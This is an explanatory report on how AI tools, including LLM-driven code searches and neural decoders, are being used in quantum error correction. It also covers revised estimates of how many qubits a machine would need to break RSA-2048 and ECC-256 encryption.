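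The experiment gives only weak evidence that the language models were better than a conventional search. A genetic algorithm, which makes random edits and keeps the best results, found codes with more logical qubits after far fewer trials. Those codes had distances of 2 or less, while the language models also found codes with distances of 6 to 12. But the genetic algorithm received no feedback about distance, so the comparison was not quite fair.

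The codes improved quickly after that. In August, *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes* (Qian and Li, 2026) reported a 288,16,18 code, which stores as much as IBM's 288,16,12 code but can correct any eight errors instead of five. Integer programming confirmed its distance. Its checks are slightly more demanding, involving up to seven qubits each. Qian and Li's system uses several AI agents that propose ideas, criticise one another's proposals and record what has worked. The agents also choose which codes get the longest distance calculations, which account for most of the computation in testing a code.

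The Unitary Foundation's *QEC Challenge* is a public leaderboard that checks every submitted code automatically. By September it had 408 submissions alongside 100 codes from the literature. The top entry encodes k = 182 logical qubits in n = 682 physical qubits and scores 1,541 on kd²/n. That score uses a distance of d = 76, which is only an upper limit, and some of the code's checks touch 32 qubits. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, warn that passing an automatic test does not by itself establish a scientific result. The top entry still needs a proof of its distance and a simulation of its error rate.

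### Scoring the whole circuit

The score kd²/n does not account for the circuit that performs the checks. Measuring a check takes several gates, and each gate can introduce a new error. IBM's simulations put errors only on the data qubits and assumed perfect checks.

*OmniQEC* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the circuit to the search in July. A fast loop ranks codes by kd²/n in seconds. A slow loop, which takes minutes to hours per code, builds the full checking circuit for the best ones, simulates it with random gate and measurement errors, and decodes the results. The language model then uses the error rates to propose the next codes.

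The search limited the total number of physical qubits, including check qubits. With 98 qubits, it found a code with a lower error rate per logical qubit than the known 72,12,6 code, which needs 144. With 240 qubits, it found one with a lower error rate per logical qubit than the gross code, which needs 288. Only two of the three language models found a code that outperformed the gross code in this way.

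These figures do not mean that a machine could do the same job with fewer qubits. Some of the study's featured codes hold only two or four logical qubits, while both older codes hold twelve. Storing twelve logical qubits in the study's 48,4,8 code would take three blocks and 144 data qubits, twice as many as the 72,12,6 code needs. The logical qubits would be more reliable, but the search measured errors per logical qubit and did not reward codes for storing more of them.

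The study's clearest result is that optimising the usual score, kd²/n, can lead a search towards worse codes. When the researchers removed the slow loop and ranked codes only by kd²/n, the search did worse than with no feedback at all, whichever of the three language models they used. With GPT-5.5, the typical error rate of the best codes was about 7 in a million for the full system, 60 in a million without feedback and 600 in a million with kd²/n alone.

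Liu and Marquardt found a similar mismatch with structured concept evolution, a method they introduced in June and extended in November. It searches a broader family called lifted-product codes. Each code is built from two small tables and a symmetry group, which determines how each table entry spreads across the qubits. At each step, the language model can change the rule for filling in the tables, their size or the group.

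One run generated 60 codes at each of 500 steps. Its best code encodes 121 logical qubits in 585 data qubits, with a distance of 24 that was confirmed exactly. Surface-code patches would need nearly 70,000 data qubits to hold as many logical qubits at that distance. The code's drawback is that each check involves up to 12 data qubits.

When the researchers scored simulated circuits instead, the search found the code 580,116,12. It has half the distance of the first code but a lower logical error rate at the tested physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.5%. It also needs fewer gates per round, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, since the code with the smaller distance also did better in another pair with equal numbers of gates. Distance gives the size of the smallest harmful error, but not how many such errors there are or how well a practical decoder handles them.

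| Code | Origin | kd²/n | Most data qubits in one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,1,7 | Surface code on Willow | 1 | 4 |
| 144,12,12 | Gross code, planned by IBM | 12 | 6 |
| 288,16,12 | IBM's search | 8 | 6 |
| 288,50,8 | IBM's search | 11.1 | 8 |
| 288,16,18 | Multi-agent search | 18 | up to 7 |
| 585,121,24 | Structured concept evolution, scored by kd²/n | 119 | 12 |
| 580,116,12 | Structured concept evolution, scored by circuit | 28.8 | 10 |

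Liu and Marquardt also made a fairer comparison with conventional search than IBM did. They replaced the language model with random changes or hill-climbing, which makes small edits to the best code so far, and kept everything else the same. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol beat all ten conventional runs on each kind of score. The smaller GPT-6 Luna had mixed results against hill-climbing. The researchers ran each model only once per score at each level of reasoning effort, so luck could explain some of the differences between models.

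The language models' programs also did extra searching of their own, and the main run took 15.7 hours, compared with about 3.6 for a random run. But GPT-6 Sol's run took only 6.3 hours and still beat every conventional run, so the extra computing is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The two main runs, one for each kind of score, cost about $270 and $230 in model fees.

### Circuits that stop errors from spreading

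A code protects data in storage, but a computer also has to prepare logical qubits and perform gates on them. A single fault during these operations can spread through later gates and cause more errors than the code can correct. Fault-tolerant circuits prevent this, and physicists have mostly designed them by hand, one task at a time.

In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) used language models to search for fault-tolerant circuits. The model writes a Python program that builds a circuit, and a separate verifier program checks whether the circuit is fault-tolerant. For a code that can correct t errors, the verifier traces every combination of up to t faults to the end of the circuit and examines the resulting errors. When a circuit only prepares a logical qubit, the quantum computer can discard an attempt that may contain a fault and start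 again. It can't do this in the middle of a long calculation, so for that case the search looks for circuits that leave enough information to correct the faults.

The system found circuits that prepare logical qubits in codes with distances up to 14. Earlier work with reinforcement learning had reached only distance 5. For the distance-5 surface code, the new circuit takes 9 steps, compared with 16 for the one found by reinforcement learning. For a gate between two logical qubits in the small 5,1,3 code, the new circuit takes 16 steps and 29 two-qubit gates, compared with 84 steps and 65 two-qubit gates for a published circuit designed by hand.

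The search worked much better when the model could test its circuits with the verifier before submitting them. On one task, all three searches with this access eliminated undetected dangerous faults in the first generation. Four searches without it needed several generations and ended with longer circuits.

The search did not always succeed. The researchers asked for a phase gate, which changes the relation between a qubit's two states, using only the qubits of one surface-code patch. After 60 generations, the search had succeeded at distance 3 but not at distance 5. It succeeded at distance 5 only when the researchers supplied extra qubits around the patch. The verifier also limits the size of the circuits, because the number of fault combinations grows rapidly with circuit size. So far it handles only Clifford circuits, which leaves out magic states.

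Other groups have used AI to shorten the algorithms that would run on logical qubits. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes eight tasks from chemistry, optimisation, physics and number theory. Claude worked largely on its own with an automatic scorer and improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

An ordinary computer can test a quantum algorithm only on small or special cases. To get past this limit, the AI agents described in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) write each program together with a proof of its correctness and resource use. Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, then checks every step. The resulting programs improved on earlier ones 290-fold for quantum arithmetic, 11-fold for a simulation relevant to fusion and 2.5-fold for one relevant to how the body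 breaks down drugs. Such improvements reduce the number of qubits or operations that a useful calculation needs, without any change to the hardware.

### From simulated noise to real machines

A proof that a code has distance 18 holds on any hardware, but the code's error rate depends on the faults of the particular machine. The simulations for OmniQEC and structured concept evolution used random, independent errors and left out leakage and bursts of errors like those on Google's chips. Liu and Marquardt's simulations also left out errors in idle qubits. Including these faults in a simulation could change how codes rank.

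Researchers can add known faults to the simulator so that the search optimises for them, but this requires measurements from a real device. For now, the studies of new codes simulate storage, and a code that stores data well may still be awkward to compute with.

Wiring is the other obstacle. Each data qubit takes part in six checks in the gross code and eight in the 288,50,8 code. On a superconducting chip, every extra connection takes up space and can disturb neighbouring qubits. Liu and Marquardt leave accounting for the connections available on particular hardware to future work. IBM Research likewise says its codes need much more work on real-world implementation before anyone can make definite claims about their usefulness.

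How soon a better code could help depends on the machine. IBM's qubits are fixed in place, so a code with different connections would probably need a new chip. A neutral-atom machine could run a new code on existing hardware if it had enough atoms, although moving atoms farther would slow each round of error correction.

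## Calculations: how many qubits a useful machine needs

A better code reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. To estimate how large a whole machine would have to be, researchers calculate how many qubits and how much time an algorithm would need on hardware with stated properties. This is called a resource estimate and, like the search for codes, it can be done without quantum hardware. The estimates have fallen steeply, and AI contributed to one of the largest drops. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic calculated that a machine using about 10,000 atoms as qubits could break a widely used form of encryption. Earlier estimates had ranged from hundreds of thousands of qubits to millions.

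### How a resource estimate works

Researchers usually estimate the resources a quantum computer would need to break public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret. The task is precisely defined, which makes estimates from different years easier to compare. Two common targets are RSA-2048 and ECC-256. RSA-2048 is secure as long as nobody can factor a certain 2,048-bit number, which has about 617 decimal digits. In ECC-256, the private key is a 256-bit number, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on an elliptic curve to itself that many times.

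Shor's 1994 work covers both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally hard for ordinary computers to break, so ECC-256 is the easier target for a quantum computer. An estimate for one system is therefore a poor guide to the other.

The calculation starts with the algorithm. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, gives two versions of an attack on ECC-256. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and arithmetic on a quantum computer consists largely of such steps. Because it is not a Clifford gate, each one uses up magic states, which makes Toffoli gates the most resource-intensive part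 of the algorithm.

The researchers next choose an error-correcting code. With 1,200 logical qubits and about a billion cycles, each logical qubit again needs an error rate below one in 10¹² per cycle. That target and the assumed physical error rate determine the code distance and therefore the number of physical qubits. The researchers also add space for preparing magic states and moving data. Google's total is under 500,000 physical qubits, or roughly 400 for each logical qubit.

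The running time depends on how many gates must run one after another. Google's researchers assume that the control system takes 10 microseconds to process a measurement and choose the next operation, and they add 50% for other delays. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million Toffoli gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. Half of the calculation is the same for every key, so a machine that had done this half in advance could find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public one.

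Google's researchers withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, but they published a zero-knowledge proof. It lets other people confirm, without seeing the circuit, that the team has one of the stated size that adds points on the curve correctly for most inputs. The proof covers a test on 9,000 random inputs. It supports the counts of logical qubits and gates, but the figure of 500,000 physical qubits still depends on assumptions about the hardware.

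### Fewer qubits, longer running times

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. It assumes superconducting qubits on a flat grid, a physical error rate of 0.1% and a cycle of one microsecond. Its formulas give about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduces the logical qubits to 1,399 but increases the Toffoli gates to 6.5 billion. On similar hardware, this attack would need under a million physical qubits and about a week.

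Almost all of the saving in qubits came from running the machine for longer. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours amount to 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits running for a week amount to 168 million. The trade still helps builders, who would find it much easier to wait a week than to make another 19 million qubits.

Reducing the number of logical qubits can also add too many steps. Babbush and colleagues cite a method for ECC-256 that needs only 1,100 logical qubits, slightly fewer than their own method, but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. The calculation would take over a thousand times as many steps as theirs, so each logical qubit would need stronger protection from errors.

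A design with fewer qubits may also be harder to build. In February 2026 the Pinnacle design, which uses qLDPC codes, lowered the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 to 98,000 superconducting qubits running for about a month. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need connections to ten others, some far away, and that the codes lack efficient decoders. They think half a million qubits with four connections each would probably be easier to make than a smaller number with such complicated wiring.

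One of the older estimates for breaking ECC-256, from *The Impact of Hardware Specifications on Reaching Quantum Advantage* (2021), was 1.7 million qubits and 6.5 days. It assumed a physical error rate of 0.05%, half the usual figure. Google's researchers compare their result with a later estimate of about nine million photonic qubits, which use particles of light.

The lowest figures for both systems come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the Caltech and Oratomic design, which for ECC-256 runs Google's circuits on neutral atoms.

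| Target | Date of estimate | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | May 2025 | Superconducting grid | under 1 million | about a week |
| RSA-2048 | February 2026 | Superconducting, long-range wiring | 98,000 | about a month |
| RSA-2048 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
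| RSA-2048 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 13,255 | about 27 years |
| ECC-256 | March 2026 | Superconducting grid | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| ECC-256 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | 10 days |
| ECC-256 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
| ECC-256 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 9,739 | about 900 days |

The 27-year and 900-day figures follow from the formulas in the paper. A machine with the headline number of 10,000 atoms would therefore take about two and a half years to find a single elliptic-curve key. For RSA-2048, a machine of roughly that size would take about a century.

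### How the atom design saves qubits

The saving comes mainly from the error-correcting code that stores the data. In the 11,961-atom version, one large block holds 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 data qubits. With check qubits included, this memory takes 5,913 atoms, or about five per logical qubit. The code's checks involve qubits that are far apart, which suits atoms because they can be moved.

Dense storage makes computing harder, because a gate has to act on a few logical qubits without disturbing the hundreds that share the same block. Cain and colleagues deal with this by moving data into a smaller block, the processor, which holds 148 logical qubits. There the machine performs code surgery, which briefly attaches extra atoms to a block to measure a joint property of chosen logical qubits. The processor uses 1,609 atoms, the surgery 1,874 and preparing magic states 2,565.

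Each surgery lasts about 13 cycles. For each Toffoli gate, fetching the data, applying the gate and returning the data takes as long as 19 surgeries on average, or about 253 cycles. At the assumed one millisecond per cycle, a Toffoli gate takes about a quarter of a second, so 90 million of them take 264 days. The 9,739-atom version saves space by using a processor that holds only ten logical qubits, but it has to fetch data more often, which makes it more than three times slower.

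Adding atoms speeds up the calculation more than proportionally. The 26,000-atom version has about twice as many atoms as the 264-day version but runs 26 times faster, because it prepares and uses up to 130 magic states at once. It would complete about 860 million cycles in its ten days, close to the number Google's machine would complete in 18 minutes. At this size, nearly all the remaining difference in running time comes from the slower cycle.

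Cain and colleagues call the estimates for the faster versions preliminary. These estimates depend on codes that the team had not yet published and on performing many surgeries in parallel. Earlier simulations had tested about ten parallel measurements, far fewer than the design needs.

### What AI did in the Oratomic work

Robert Huang, who co-wrote the paper, described AI's role to TIME magazine. *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the team's key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse", too poorly for the design to work. Expecting nothing useful, Huang then tried OpenEvolve, the same evolutionary search software that IBM used.

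The software tried thousands of ideas, and Huang said that it combined earlier results in a "novel way". Its proposals greatly improved some of the most important algorithms in the paper. The researchers then spent months checking its output. Huang thought that without AI, the team would probably have tried a few ideas, seen them fail and concluded that the design was impossible.

The authors told TIME that AI had been "instrumental", and Dolev Bluvstein, Oratomic's chief executive, said there was "no question" that it had sped up the work. Preskill, also an author, was surprised by how far the number of qubits needed fell, but said people were still the main drivers of the research because they asked the right questions and guided the AI towards useful answers.

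Ostrovsky wrote that the draft did not mention AI, but the appendices of the posted paper identify the parts it helped with. An "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" found the three memory codes and the 148-qubit processor code. A similar search produced the decoder, which runs five versions of a known method with different settings and keeps the most probable correction. For details, the appendices cite *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*, a paper then in preparation, which is probably the follow-up on the use of AI that Bluvstein promised.

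Other essential parts came from earlier work, including Google's circuits, the basic methods of code surgery and the processor code in the smallest version. AI therefore improved some components of a design that people had put together.

Huang's account is a recollection by a founder of the company, with no comparison to a conventional search. Liu and Marquardt's controlled runs make it more believable, because their language models beat random changes and hill-climbing on the same broad family of codes. One of their later runs, limited to nine data qubits per check, produced a code with 117 logical qubits in 585 data qubits at distance 20. Oratomic's processor code needs 1,122 data qubits for 148 logical qubits at a distance of at most 20. If the newer code could do the processor's job, it would save about 800 of the 11,961 atoms, or 7%, but nobody has yet worked out the surgery for it.

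The months of checking also limited the gain in speed. Because checking is intellectual work, better software could shorten it without new hardware. Liu and Marquardt's program proved that the distance of their code is exactly 20, but Oratomic's largest memory code has nine times as many data qubits. Oratomic gives only upper limits on the distance of its codes.

### Thompson's objection

Jeff Thompson, the Princeton physicist who also questioned the design's speed, told TIME that many of its assumptions were "untested". He added that shrinking the machine is "very easy" if "you just assume better qubits". Both sides have a financial interest, since Thompson runs a rival neutral-atom company and the paper's authors all hold shares in Oratomic.

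Cain and colleagues' estimate is so much lower than the others mostly because they use denser codes and movable atoms. Better gates do not explain the difference, since all three estimates assume similar physical error rates. Gidney and Ekerå assumed 0.1% in 2019, Google's researchers assumed the same in 2026, and Cain and colleagues use nearly the same figure.

But Thompson is right that the machine would not work with the atoms available today. To finish the ECC-256 calculation with 90% probability, the 11,961-atom version needs a physical error rate of 0.070%. A version with 13,255 atoms and a stronger memory code tolerates 0.093%. In Preskill's list, the 448-atom array has a two-qubit gate error of 0.46%, about five times what the larger version tolerates. Quantinuum's trapped ions already reach 0.08%, but on a machine with 98 qubits.

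The result is very sensitive to this number. For the stronger code, the researchers assume that the logical error rate is proportional to the twelfth power of the physical error rate. If the physical error rate doubled from 0.093% to 0.186%, logical errors would be 2¹², or 4,096, times as frequent. A machine designed to run for 264 days would then fail after about 15 hours on average.

The logical error rates are themselves extrapolations. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the larger codes fail too rarely to simulate, so the researchers simulated noisier qubits and extended the curve to lower error rates. If the distance search missed a few small harmful errors, they might not affect the simulated points but could cause most failures at lower error rates.

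The simulated noise is also simple, with errors in gates, preparation and measurement but none while atoms wait or move. However, it also leaves out an advantage of atoms. Cain and colleagues expect at least half of real errors to be lost atoms, which the machine can detect and therefore correct more easily.

The team has not simulated many of the surgeries. It tested one on the small processor code and found error rates within a factor of ten of those for storage, but left detailed simulations of the larger ones to future work. The assumed cycle time is also uncertain, because a recent experiment on a smaller array took several milliseconds per cycle. At five milliseconds, the 264-day calculation would take 3.6 years.

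Google's estimate is open to a similar objection, because it too relies on better hardware as well as better mathematics. It assumes that errors fall faster with code size than they do on Willow. At the suppression factor measured on Willow, each logical qubit would need about 7,900 physical qubits to reach an error rate of one in 10¹², so 1,200 logical qubits would need about 9.5 million. Google gets to under 500,000 partly through this assumption and partly by packing idle logical qubits more densely.

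### An AI-assisted proof about quantum speed-ups

AI is also changing what researchers know about the uses of quantum computers. In November 2026, David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the company's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean checked the main theorem.

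The theorem is about how many times a computer has to read its input. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. For most such strings, an ordinary computer can estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm would answer yes, using at most a fixed power of the number of reads the quantum algorithm needs. An exponential advantage in reads is therefore impossible on most random inputs. Shor's method avoids this limit because its input is a function that repeats in a regular pattern, and the method finds the period.

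This result helps researchers choose problems with a suitable structure. It doesn't limit total computing time, because a computer may need few reads but a lot of processing. It also doesn't reduce the number of qubits any known algorithm needs.

### What a lower estimate changes

A lower estimate brings a working machine closer only if the number of qubits is the limiting factor. Cain and colleagues cite a version of the Pinnacle design that needs 1.1 million qubits and a year to break RSA-2048 with a one-millisecond cycle, while their own design needs 102,000 qubits and 97 days. If builders could double the number of atoms usable as qubits every year, which is purely an assumption, this elevenfold reduction would save them about three and a half years.

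That saving disappears if another requirement takes longer to meet. An atom-based machine would still need gates about five times as accurate as those of the 448-atom array. It would also have to keep errors low, run fast cycles and replace lost atoms, all at the same time and for months at a time. Caltech said that quantum computers could "in theory" be operational by the end of the decade, but that larger arrays with low error rates will require further technological advances.

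Long running times would also slow development. The operators of the 11,961-atom machine would have to wait 264 days to learn whether a full run had worked, because a logical error can go unnoticed until they check the final answer. They could find many faults with shorter tests, but the rarest would appear only in long runs. The 26,000-atom version would be easier to debug, so builders may prefer it even though it is larger.

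A lower estimate can still speed up the hardware indirectly by attracting people and money. In Oratomic's launch statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Bluvstein said the founders had all thought commercially useful quantum computers were "far away" until this research changed their minds. The company launched in March 2026 and had raised $475 million by October, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+*. The money can pay for lasers, engineers and parallel experiments.

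Better codes alone cannot shrink the atom design much further. The company QuEra has simulated codes that need just over two physical qubits per logical qubit, but so far only for storage. Even if the memory took no space, the 11,961-atom version would need about 6,000 atoms to compute. Cain and colleagues expect denser codes to save at most a factor of two, and think that much larger savings would require algorithms that use fewer logical qubits, as well as more accurate physical qubits. They think the running time could fall further, by more than a factor of ten, with better algorithms and error correction.

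## Decoder tests: AI that reads error signals

Both Google's and Oratomic's designs for a code-breaking machine depend on a good decoder. A more accurate decoder lets the machine use smaller codes, but one that runs too slowly can nearly stop it. Physicists have tested AI decoders on simulated errors, on data recorded from real chips and, in a few small cases, on a quantum processor while it was running.

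### From check results to a correction

A decoder works from changes in the check results. Physicists call a change from one round to the next a detection event. On a surface code, one flipped data qubit usually sets off two neighbouring checks. A measurement mistake sets off the same check in two successive rounds, because the result changes and then changes back. When several flipped qubits lie in a row, each check between them touches two flips, which cancel out, so the chain sets off only the checks at its ends.

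The standard method, minimum-weight perfect matching, pairs detection events with each other or with the edge of the patch, where a chain of errors can end without causing a detection event. An error with probability p has the weight log((1 − p)/p), so rarer errors have larger weights. The program finds the pairing with the smallest total weight.

Suppose four events lie on a line, with gaps of one, three and one steps between them. Pairing the two events at each end takes 1 + 1 = 2 errors. Pairing the middle two with each other and the outer two with each other takes 3 + 5 = 8 errors. If each error has a 1% chance, the probabilities are about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶, so matching chooses the two-error explanation. The decoder only has to determine correctly whether the errors together flipped the logical qubit, so it doesn't have to identify every error.

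Matching is fast but approximate. Its basic form treats bit flips and phase flips as unrelated, although one fault often causes both. It also assumes that each error sets off at most two checks, whereas a leaked qubit can disturb its neighbours for several rounds. More accurate versions account for some of these correlations or combine many matching solutions, but they take longer.

### What happens when a decoder falls behind

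If a decoder takes longer to process a round of error checks than the quantum computer takes to produce it, unprocessed rounds pile up. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, this is harmless during Clifford gates, because software can keep track of the corrections and catch up later. But a gate that uses up a magic state has to wait for the decoder. The checks continue during the wait, producing more rounds to decode.

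Let g be the normal time between such gates and T_k the time at which the machine reaches the k-th one. Then

T_(k+1) = r·T_k + g

If the decoder is 10% too slow, the machine takes about 1,400 times as long as it should to reach the hundredth gate and 9.5 million times as long to reach the two-hundredth. The attacks on encryption need tens of millions of these gates or more.

A laboratory can process more rounds per second by sharing them among several decoders. Latency, the delay before a particular answer comes back, is harder to shorten. Google's 18-minute attack on ECC-256 assumes that the control system responds within 10 microseconds. If the response took 500 microseconds, with the same 50% allowance for other delays, the calculation would last about 15 hours.

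A decoder that usually takes 200 nanoseconds can still cause a backlog if it sometimes takes 50 microseconds. Neural networks have an advantage here because most of them do the same amount of computing whatever errors occur.

### How a neural network learns to decode

Programmers train a neural decoder on many syndromes paired with the correct yes-or-no answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to make wrong answers rarer. In a simulation, programmers know the correct answers because they know which errors occurred. On a real chip, physicists prepare a known logical state and measure it at the end to see whether it flipped.

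Google trains its AlphaQubit decoders for the Willow chip in three stages: first on general simulated noise, then on a simulation fitted to the chip's measured errors, and finally on some of the chip's own recorded results. Most of the examples come from simulation, so the chip doesn't need to run as long to produce training data.

The network can learn from the recorded results about faults missing from the simulator. If two distant checks often fire together, the network can use the pattern without anyone explaining its cause. This works only for faults that appear repeatedly in the data. Bursts that happen once an hour, like those on Google's chip, would give the network very few examples.

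The original AlphaQubit, published in 2024, was more accurate than plain matching. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (Lange, Fjeldså and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same data from Google's distance-7 experiment, plain matching gives a suppression factor Λ of about 1.56 and AlphaQubit gives 2.14. More elaborate forms of matching do better than 1.56, so these figures overstate AlphaQubit's advantage over the best matching decoders.

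AlphaQubit was also too slow to use during a computation. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, is 9.6 times faster at distance 11, and a smaller real-time version is another 6 times faster, as Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) report in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. Since the real-time version takes just under a microsecond per cycle, the original must have taken tens of microseconds. Some of the speedup came from newer chips.

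### Tests on simulated errors

Simulation is the only way to test decoders on codes larger than today's processors can hold. Senior and colleagues simulated a future chip that improves on Willow about as much as Willow improved on its predecessor, Sycamore. At distance 23, the full version of AlphaQubit 2 made 7.3 logical errors per 100 billion cycles, close to the rate of the best slow decoder. It took less than 100 microseconds per cycle at every distance tested, up to 27. This is fast enough for trapped ions and neutral atoms, which have slower cycles, but far too slow for superconducting qubits.

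The real-time version kept up with superconducting qubits up to distance 11 on the surface code and distance 9 on the colour code. Its error rate at distance 11 was about twice that of the full version. Although it kept up with the rounds, its latency was not short. Google's team puts the delay at under 500 microseconds, and a rival group puts it at up to a millisecond.

That group built its decoder, Rapids, for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) replaced most multiplications with bit shifts and additions, which take up less of the chip. They also gave each layer of the network its own circuit, so one layer can process a new round while the next layer is still processing the previous one.

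At distance 19, Rapids takes less than a microsecond per round on one FPGA and has a latency of 20 microseconds. Using two FPGAs reduces the latency to 13 microseconds. Adding more would reduce it only to about 8 microseconds, because signals take time to pass between FPGAs. On the simulated chip, Rapids made nearly 10 times fewer logical errors than matching and 240 times fewer than union-find, a simpler method. Union-find was the only method that other groups had shown running in real time at this distance.

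Rapids also works on IBM's gross code, where it was 16 times more accurate than a real-time version of Relay, a conventional decoder. Using five times as much decoding hardware cut the logical error rate a hundredfold, with almost no loss of speed. A laboratory can therefore improve accuracy somewhat by adding ordinary chips, which are much easier to obtain than good qubits.

Jin and colleagues estimate that a custom chip would have a latency of 6.5 microseconds and use about 10 watts, compared with 250 watts for an FPGA. But each revision of the chip would have to be manufactured, a delay that FPGAs avoid.

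### Tests on recorded data

Recorded data contain all the faults of a real processor, and researchers can reuse the data without running the processor again. On Google's Willow recordings, AlphaQubit 2 was about as accurate as the original AlphaQubit. Its real-time version was almost as accurate, and more accurate than the real-time decoder Google had used in the experiment.

Each new chip has different faults, so a decoder that takes months to adapt would slow development. Lange and colleagues built a decoder from small neural networks that each process a distance-3 tile of the surface code. For larger codes, they reuse the same network on more tiles and add a small layer to combine the results. Most versions have a few million parameters, and the team trained almost all of them on a single graphics processor in at most a few days.

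The decoder beat matching on data from a recent IBM processor at distances 3 and 5, and came close to AlphaQubit on Google's data. It was also tested on a step in lattice surgery, which performs logical gates by temporarily merging two surface-code patches. With two distance-3 patches, it inferred the result of the merger more reliably than matching did. Most decoder tests only store a qubit, so this is evidence that learned decoders can also work on logical operations. However, the researchers decoded the merger only after the experiment had ended.

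### Live correction

In a live test, the decoder has to receive signals from the processor, work out an answer and send it back in time for the next operation. Yang, Sun and colleagues did this in Shenzhen with a distance-3 surface code on 17 superconducting qubits (*Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, 2026). The neural network took 124 nanoseconds. The whole loop, from the end of the measurement pulse to the start of the correction pulse, took 550 nanoseconds, well within the 1.25-microsecond cycle.

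Collecting the signals and passing them through the electronics took the other 426 nanoseconds, so even an instant decoder would make this loop only 1.3 times faster. Larger codes will need more complicated networks, so decoding could become a bigger share of the delay. The team estimates that today's best FPGAs could run its type of network for codes up to about distance 13.

The logical qubit failed in about 6.9% of rounds with the learned decoder running live, compared with 7.2% when the team used matching on the recorded data afterwards. The difference is within the measurement uncertainty, so the experiment showed that a learned decoder can work live without losing accuracy, but not that it is more accurate than matching at this size. The researchers also applied corrections in the middle of a circuit with a non-Clifford rotation, where tracking errors in software is not enough. The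 corrections preserved more of the logical state, although the rotation was not fault-tolerant.

Quantinuum ran a more demanding computation with real-time decoding on Helios. One of the two codes it used holds eight logical qubits in 30 physical qubits. At seven points in the computation, the next operation depended on a decoded measurement, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible paths. Ur Rehman reports that in a separate test, decoding on graphics processors cut the logical error from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations.

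This result isn't evidence for AI, because graphics processors can run both conventional decoders and neural networks. Quantinuum had already decoded errors in real time on ordinary processors in 2021. Rounds on Helios are also slow, so a decoder has much more time than it would on a superconducting chip.

| Decoder | Source of the errors | Largest code in the test | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit 2, real-time version | Simulation | Distance 11 | Under 1 µs per cycle; latency under 500 µs |
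| Rapids | Simulation | Distance 19 | Under 1 µs per round; latency 20 µs |
| Lange and colleagues' modular decoder | Recordings from IBM and Google chips | Distance 7 | Decoded afterwards |
| Yang and colleagues' neural decoder | Live superconducting processor | Distance 3 | 0.55 µs for the whole loop |
| Quantinuum's decoder, not necessarily AI | Live trapped-ion processor | 8 logical qubits in 30 physical qubits | Fast enough for Helios |

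### Searching for better decoders

AI can also help write a conventional decoder, as it did for Oratomic's design. Evolutionary search can do this without a language model, as Dueñez, Hernandez Sanchez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evolving Decoding Algorithms for Quantum Error Correction*. They broke published decoders for qLDPC codes into 38 types of building block. A program then recombined the blocks at random and kept the best results. Each of the twelve searches took one to three hours on 120 parallel processes.

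The decoders in this family use belief propagation, which estimates how likely each error is by repeatedly passing estimates between qubits and checks. One evolved decoder made 23% fewer errors than a fast reference version and took 36% less time. Some searches that started from random code rediscovered a standard method and improved its settings. In simulations of a 144-qubit code, the best evolved decoder failed 310 times in 24,500 trials, compared with 431 for a published decoder that took seven times as long.

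Part of the gain came before the search began. Writing the published decoders in a common form exposed a setting that the standard software had hidden. Changing that setting made the decoders 17 to 41 times faster, though less accurate. Dueñez and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge in the building blocks mattered more than the search method. Their decoders are still far too slow to decode in real time on superconducting hardware. On a workstation, the one with 23% fewer errors takes about 8 milliseconds to decode six rounds, which Willow would produce in less than 7 microseconds.

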